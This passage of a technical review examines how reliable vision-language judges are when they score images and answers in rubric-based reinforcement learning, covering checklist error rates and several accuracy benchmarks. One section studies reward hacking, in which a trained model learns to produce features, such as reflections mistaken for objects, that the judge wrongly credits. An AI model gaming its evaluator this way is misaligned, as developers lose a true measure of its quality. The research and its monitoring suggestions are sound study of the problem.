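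That is still large compared with the differences that matter in training. Suppose one image meets all ten criteria and another meets nine. The better image scores higher about 70% of the time, the two tie about 23% of the time, and the worse image scores higher about 7% of the time. With 18 criteria, the standard error falls to about 0.05, but the chance that every verdict is correct falls to 40%. At the 91.9% accuracy that *Arena-T2I Hard* measured for an earlier Qwen judge, all ten verdicts are correct only 43% of the time.

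RLR3's test examples have 3.15 criteria on average, so independent errors at 95% accuracy would leave about 85% of answers without a mistake. The actual figure was 87.3%, which suggests that errors cluster slightly. A graph of questions makes them cluster much more. If the judge wrongly answers "no" to question 1 for a perfect picture of three red cups on a wooden table, the system also records "no" for questions 2, 3 and 6, which depend on it, and the score drops from 6/6 to 2/6.

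### Why training favours the false positives

This arithmetic treats errors as random, and random errors mostly average out over many images. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score *J* into the true reward, a bias *B* that depends on features of the output, and random noise *ε*:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

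Reward hacking occurs when training increases *B* instead of the true reward. It comes from errors that the generator can learn to cause. A bias that is the same for every output does not cause reward hacking, because it shifts the judge's scores by a constant, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, and GRPO cancels constants out.

Suppose a generator makes 20 images for the cups prompt. All of them show two cups, but one has a reflection that the judge mistakes for a third. The judge is right about the number of cups in 19 of the 20 images, or 95%. If the verdicts on the other criteria are the same for every image, the reward for the image with the reflection is 4.4 standard deviations above the group average, and the rewards for the rest are 0.2 below it. Training then reinforces reflections, so the next batch contains more of them and the judge gives more false positives, even though the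 judge hasn't changed. Training also makes images that the judge wrongly rejects rarer, so false negatives tend to become harder to notice.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with written answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained a language model with a weak judge and with a strong one. Every 25 steps, they calculated the percentage of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

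| Judge used in training | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8 | 15–21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5 | 19–28 |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the stronger judges on about 92% of criteria before training, yet up to 28% of the new credit it gave was wrong. Part of that gap would exist even without reward hacking, because a verdict that changes between checks is more likely to be a borderline case. This is a less convincing explanation for the rise under GPT-4o-mini, whose rewards kept climbing while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for image generators.

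### What a checklist gains and loses without explanations

Short answers are easy to audit. A person can check a "yes" to "Are there exactly three cups?" in a few seconds from the picture alone. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, one annotator labelled 1,810 such questions. Developers can also use short answers to monitor a training run. *Rubric Dropout* uses a second, stronger judge and calculates the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger one rejects. A rise in that share is a warning sign that a single overall score might hide.

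Short answers also take less computation. Ban and colleagues generated about 173,000 images in one full training run of FLUX.2-dev. At 18 questions per image, the judge may have to give about 3 million answers, and even one sentence of explanation per answer would add a lot of computation. The judge can answer many questions in a single call, and in *Arena-T2I Hard* this was slightly more accurate than asking them separately. The two methods gave the same answer 93.8% of the time, so some verdicts depend on which other questions the judge sees.

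Without an explanation, mistakes are harder to diagnose. A bare "yes" to the question about three cups doesn't show that the judge counted a reflection. Mahmoud and colleagues used their judges' explanations, among other evidence, to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 34.6% it read something into the answer, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. Explanations may be post hoc, but they can still suggest how to reword a criterion. Developers could ask for them on a small sample of images, separately from computing the reward, and check whether asking changes the verdicts.

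A checklist also misses any defect its criteria don't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A judge free to comment on anything might have mentioned these declines, although it might also have invented faults.

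Ban and colleagues found their unforeseen defects by reviewing 205 images in which the trained FLUX.2-dev had done badly. Many contained garbled text that nobody had requested, or looked like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The team wrote a question to detect each defect and used the answers as vetoes. An image with garbled text loses any positive preference reward, but an image without it gains nothing. According to Gemini, the win rate was 63.5% with the vetoes, much better than the 52.6% from rewarding images for passing the new checks. But the vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without them.

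## How accurate vision-language judges are on single criteria

A model checking another model's rationale usually judges one narrow question at a time, such as which answer contains less made-up content or whether an arm in an image bends the wrong way, so the check is only as reliable as the model's accuracy on such questions. The judge in *Arena-T2I Hard* was usually right on simple yes-or-no questions, but vision-language models do much worse on broader criteria and closer comparisons.

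### Preferences labelled criterion by criterion

Most benchmarks record one overall preference per pair of answers, so a judge can do well on them without telling the criteria apart. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) records a separate preference for each criterion. It has 299 open-ended prompts about images and 126 reasoning problems, each with two answers written by vision-language models. Three annotators compared the answers on one criterion at a time. The team kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie, which left 1,425 labels.

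Different criteria can favor different answers. Suppose a picture shows three red cups on a table by a window. Answer 1 mentions only the cups. Answer 2 also mentions the table and the window, but adds a spoon that isn't there. People would prefer answer 2 for completeness and answer 1 for not inventing anything. A judge resolves the conflict only if it gets both preferences right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and a judge that prefers the same answer on both criteria never would.

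The table shows percentages, with the result for open-ended prompts first and reasoning problems second.

| Judge | Single criteria right | All criteria right for a prompt | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 / 80.9 | 32.8 / 53.2 | 43.1 / 65.8 |
| o3 | 69.2 / 77.9 | 31.1 / 44.4 | 42.7 / 62.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 / 77.4 | 29.8 / 45.2 | 38.5 / 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 / 69.8 | 31.4 / 41.3 | 44.9 / 55.2 |
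| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 / 69.3 | 31.8 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 / 73.1 | 28.8 / 41.3 | 37.9 / 52.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 / 69.8 | 30.4 / 37.3 | 33.7 / 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 / 55.3 | 9.4 / 16.7 | 17.3 / 25.6 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 / 54.5 | 17.7 / 19.0 | 20.4 / 24.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 / 59.5 | 18.1 / 11.9 | 8.4 / 13.2 |

Even o4-mini gets every criterion right on only a third of the open-ended prompts, about what independent errors on single criteria would produce. But these cases are hard, because the team dropped every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about overall quality, and mostly kept pairs with conflicts. This filter may also have made the set especially hard for those three models.

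UnifiedReward scores well below chance on conflicts because it usually prefers the same answer on every criterion. It did so on 83.5% of the open-ended prompts with a conflict, compared with about 35% for o4-mini.

The judges R1-Reward, UnifiedReward and LLaVA-Critic-R1 all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to judge from overall preferences. All three became better than the original model at choosing the answer that refers more to visible details, by up to 9.0 points on open-ended prompts and 17.3 on reasoning problems. They did not reliably improve at choosing the answer with fewer false details, and on reasoning problems all three got worse at it, although the percentages imply only 58 such labels. Checking a rationale requires this second ability, because a rationale can mention many details and get them wrong.

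Stronger models are better at spotting false details, but they still make many mistakes. GPT-5 chose the more accurate answer on 75.7% of open-ended prompts and 82.8% of reasoning problems. GPT-4o did so on 65.7% and 55.2%, though it may do better on the single questions that He and colleagues gave it.

Xiong and colleagues gave the judges one criterion at a time, whereas RationalRewards and many other judges assess all their dimensions in one output. When GPT-4o judged all the criteria together, the share of open-ended conflicts it resolved fell from 44.9% to 26.3%. GPT-5's share rose from 38.5% to 43.5%, so the effect depends on the model. But in seven of eight comparisons, covering four judges and both kinds of task, judging the criteria together made the judge less likely to detect that they favoured different answers. The team attributes this to each verdict a model writes influencing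 the next.

A judge can therefore have high preference accuracy because its overall impression is usually right, while its dimension scores mostly repeat that impression. Suppose the prompt asks for three cups on a table, and the judge compares an image of three cups on a warped table with one of two cups on a flawless table. It prefers the first, as people do, but scores it higher for visual quality as well as text faithfulness, even though the second image has better visual quality. A developer reading the scores wouldn't learn that the generator warps tables, and training the generator on their average would do less to correct the problem than training it on accurate scores.

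### Ranking and scoring

A judge can also rank outputs correctly but score them unreliably. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a judge's output predicts the score a person would give. It tested LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,717 written answers to questions about images, each scored from 1 to 5 by one person.

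Their method, conformal prediction, turns a judge's output into a range of plausible human scores. For each answer, the team recorded the log-probability that the judge gave to each of the five possible scores. They used half of the answers to learn how these numbers relate to human scores and how large the errors are. In its simplest form, the method finds the error *q̂* that 90% of predictions stay within, and gives each new prediction *ŷ* the interval:

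$$C=[\hat y-\hat q,\ \hat y+\hat q]$$

If *q̂* is 1.5 and the predicted score is 3.2, the interval runs from 1.7 to 4.7. About 90% of such intervals should contain the human score. The main results come from a variant that estimates how likely each human score is, so the interval's width can differ between answers.

The intervals averaged 2.85 points wide for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4, on a scale that spans 4 points. This is barely better than having no judge. According to the published counts of human scores, an interval from 2 to 5 for every answer would be 3 points wide and contain 88.8% of the scores. A judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of the human score 76.4% of the time, compared with 70.3 to 76.1% for the real judges.

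The intervals vary considerably by task. These are LLaVA-Critic's results on seven of the fourteen sets:

| Set | Content | Interval width | Correlation with human scores | Within one point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench | aesthetics | 2.08 | 0.40 | 88.3 |
| WIT | general knowledge | 2.38 | 0.16 | 78.7 |
| COCO | everyday scenes | 2.43 | 0.36 | 84.9 |
| ChartQA | charts | 3.08 | 0.51 | 73.2 |
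| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 3.37 | 0.38 | 65.1 |
| DiffusionDB | AI-generated images | 3.41 | 0.09 | 57.2 |
| InfographicsVQA | infographics | 3.50 | 0.41 | 69.3 |

The interval widths cover 52 to 88% of the 4-point range. The abstract gives about 40 to 70%, apparently because it divides by the five possible scores. The other two judges ordered the tasks similarly, so the differences between tasks don't come from one model's weaknesses. A narrow interval doesn't always mean good judging. WIT has one of the narrowest intervals but also one of the lowest correlations, which could happen if people gave most of its answers similar scores.

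ChartQA is the main example of good ranking with poor scoring, because it has the highest correlation of the fourteen sets (0.51) but a wide interval. The paper's title overstates how well the judges rank answers, since 0.51 is a moderate correlation and the judges reached only 0.30 to 0.46 over all the sets. The judges also didn't choose between two answers, so the study measured ranking only indirectly.

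All three judges scored bad answers too high and excellent answers too low. LLaVA-Critic overrated answers with a human score of 1 by 1.73 points on average and underrated those with a 5 by 0.74. Noise in the human scores would produce some of this pattern by itself, since an answer that one strict person scored 1 may deserve a 2.

Noisy labels may also explain much of the interval width. On Polaris, a set of image captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic's intervals were only 0.68 points wide and its correlation was 0.91. Polaris differs in task as well as labels, so either or both could explain the narrower intervals. Phi-4's correlation on the same set was only 0.13, so good labels don't guarantee a high correlation for every judge.

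Scores on single criteria can also be unstable. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Alam, 2026), VLMs marked the same university exam answers five times. The marks agreed well overall, but 50.2 to 63.6% of criteria received a different mark in at least one run.

The harm from unreliable scores depends on how developers use them. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a judge that squeezed all its scores evenly towards the middle would still give the generator useful feedback. A fixed threshold is more vulnerable. *RationalRewards* revises the prompt only when a score falls below 3.0, so an image that deserves 2.0 but gets 3.2 stays as it is. Wang and colleagues claim that their judge gives steadier scores, but this wouldn't help if those scores were consistently too high.

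### How people and models weigh the attributes of an image

Xiong and Kumar and their colleagues studied judges of written answers, while Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson studied judges of generated images in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2026). More than 40 AI researchers and several vision-language models compared pairs of images overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present.

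Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models align well with people on the overall rating. The correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.50 for PickScore, a small scalar model. On single attributes, GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.34 for style to 0.50 for objects. People agreed with each other much more. College students' ratings of a subset of the pairs had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with the researchers' ratings.

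People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the requested objects were present, but Claude's overall rating correlated highly with that attribute. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were only weakly related to each other, whereas people's ratings of composition and objects, for example, tended to agree. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings would also weaken these relationships.

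An attribute's correlation with overall preferences doesn't measure how much weight it is given. If nearly every image contained the requested objects, missing objects would rarely decide a comparison, even if people cared a lot about them. But a real difference in weighting between the judge and people would matter in training. A judge that mainly checks for objects agrees with people as long as many images lack them. Once the generator has learned to include the requested objects, most pairs differ only in other ways, where the judge's preferences are less like people's. Its accuracy on the original pairs would not reveal this.

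To test attributes separately, the team built artificial test sets with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies, half with normal joint angles and half with impossible ones. For composition, a model had to judge whether one object was in the stated direction from another. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2 | 99 | 79 |
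| Best model fine-tuned for the task | 57.6 | 91.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8 | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The commercial models did no better than guessing on anatomy, and fine-tuning helped little. Anatomy wasn't their weakest attribute when they compared ordinary generated images, so the result may be partly specific to rendered bodies. The result also concerns joint angles, not extra fingers or merged limbs.

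The models often called normal but dynamic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, impossible. A generator trained on such a judge could learn to avoid people in motion. The team told the models to write down the joint angles before deciding. The angles were reasonable, but the verdicts did not improve, and accuracy was still only 46% for GPT and Gemini and 54% for Claude.

### Results with newer judges

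None of these three studies tested a commercial model newer than GPT-5, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the latest models. Other studies suggest that the same problems are now smaller but remain.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B on more than 4,000 outputs with a deliberate error. The 40 kinds of error included a wrong colour, a shadow pointing towards the light and a misspelt shop sign. People checked that each error justified a lower score. In some settings, the judges missed more than half of the errors. They did worse on generated images than on written answers, and more reasoning didn't consistently help.

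Judges were most reliable when choosing between the correct and the altered output, and least reliable when scoring one output alone. This supports the finding that judges rank better than they score, although the tests used different measures. In single scoring, an error counted as missed if the score stayed the same, so a coarse scale could hide a judge's small reaction to the error.

Khan and colleagues also found that some judges named an error in their rationale but didn't lower the score. Such a rationale would pass a test of visual grounding, and a person reading it would learn about the error, but a generator trained on the score would not be penalised for the error.

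Averages over many criteria are more accurate than verdicts on single criteria. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) had Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 Max assess translations of text in 440 images, using a separate rubric for each image. Both judges ranked the four translation models in the same order as people did, though their average scores were all slightly too high, by about 1.8 points. These results are good evidence that the judges can compare models, but they don't show how often a judge was right about a single criterion.

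*VisionQ* tested 21 judges on 309 questions about which image in a computer vision paper is best on a named criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the paper's authors 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing and 62.5% and 68.2% for two human raters on the questions they could decide. When *VisionQ* replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", six judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. The judges may have ignored the criterion, or the authors' preferred image may usually have also been the best overall. *Multi-Crit*'s conflicting pairs could help separate these explanations, because a judge that ignores the criterion would pick the same winner for both criteria and get exactly one wrong.
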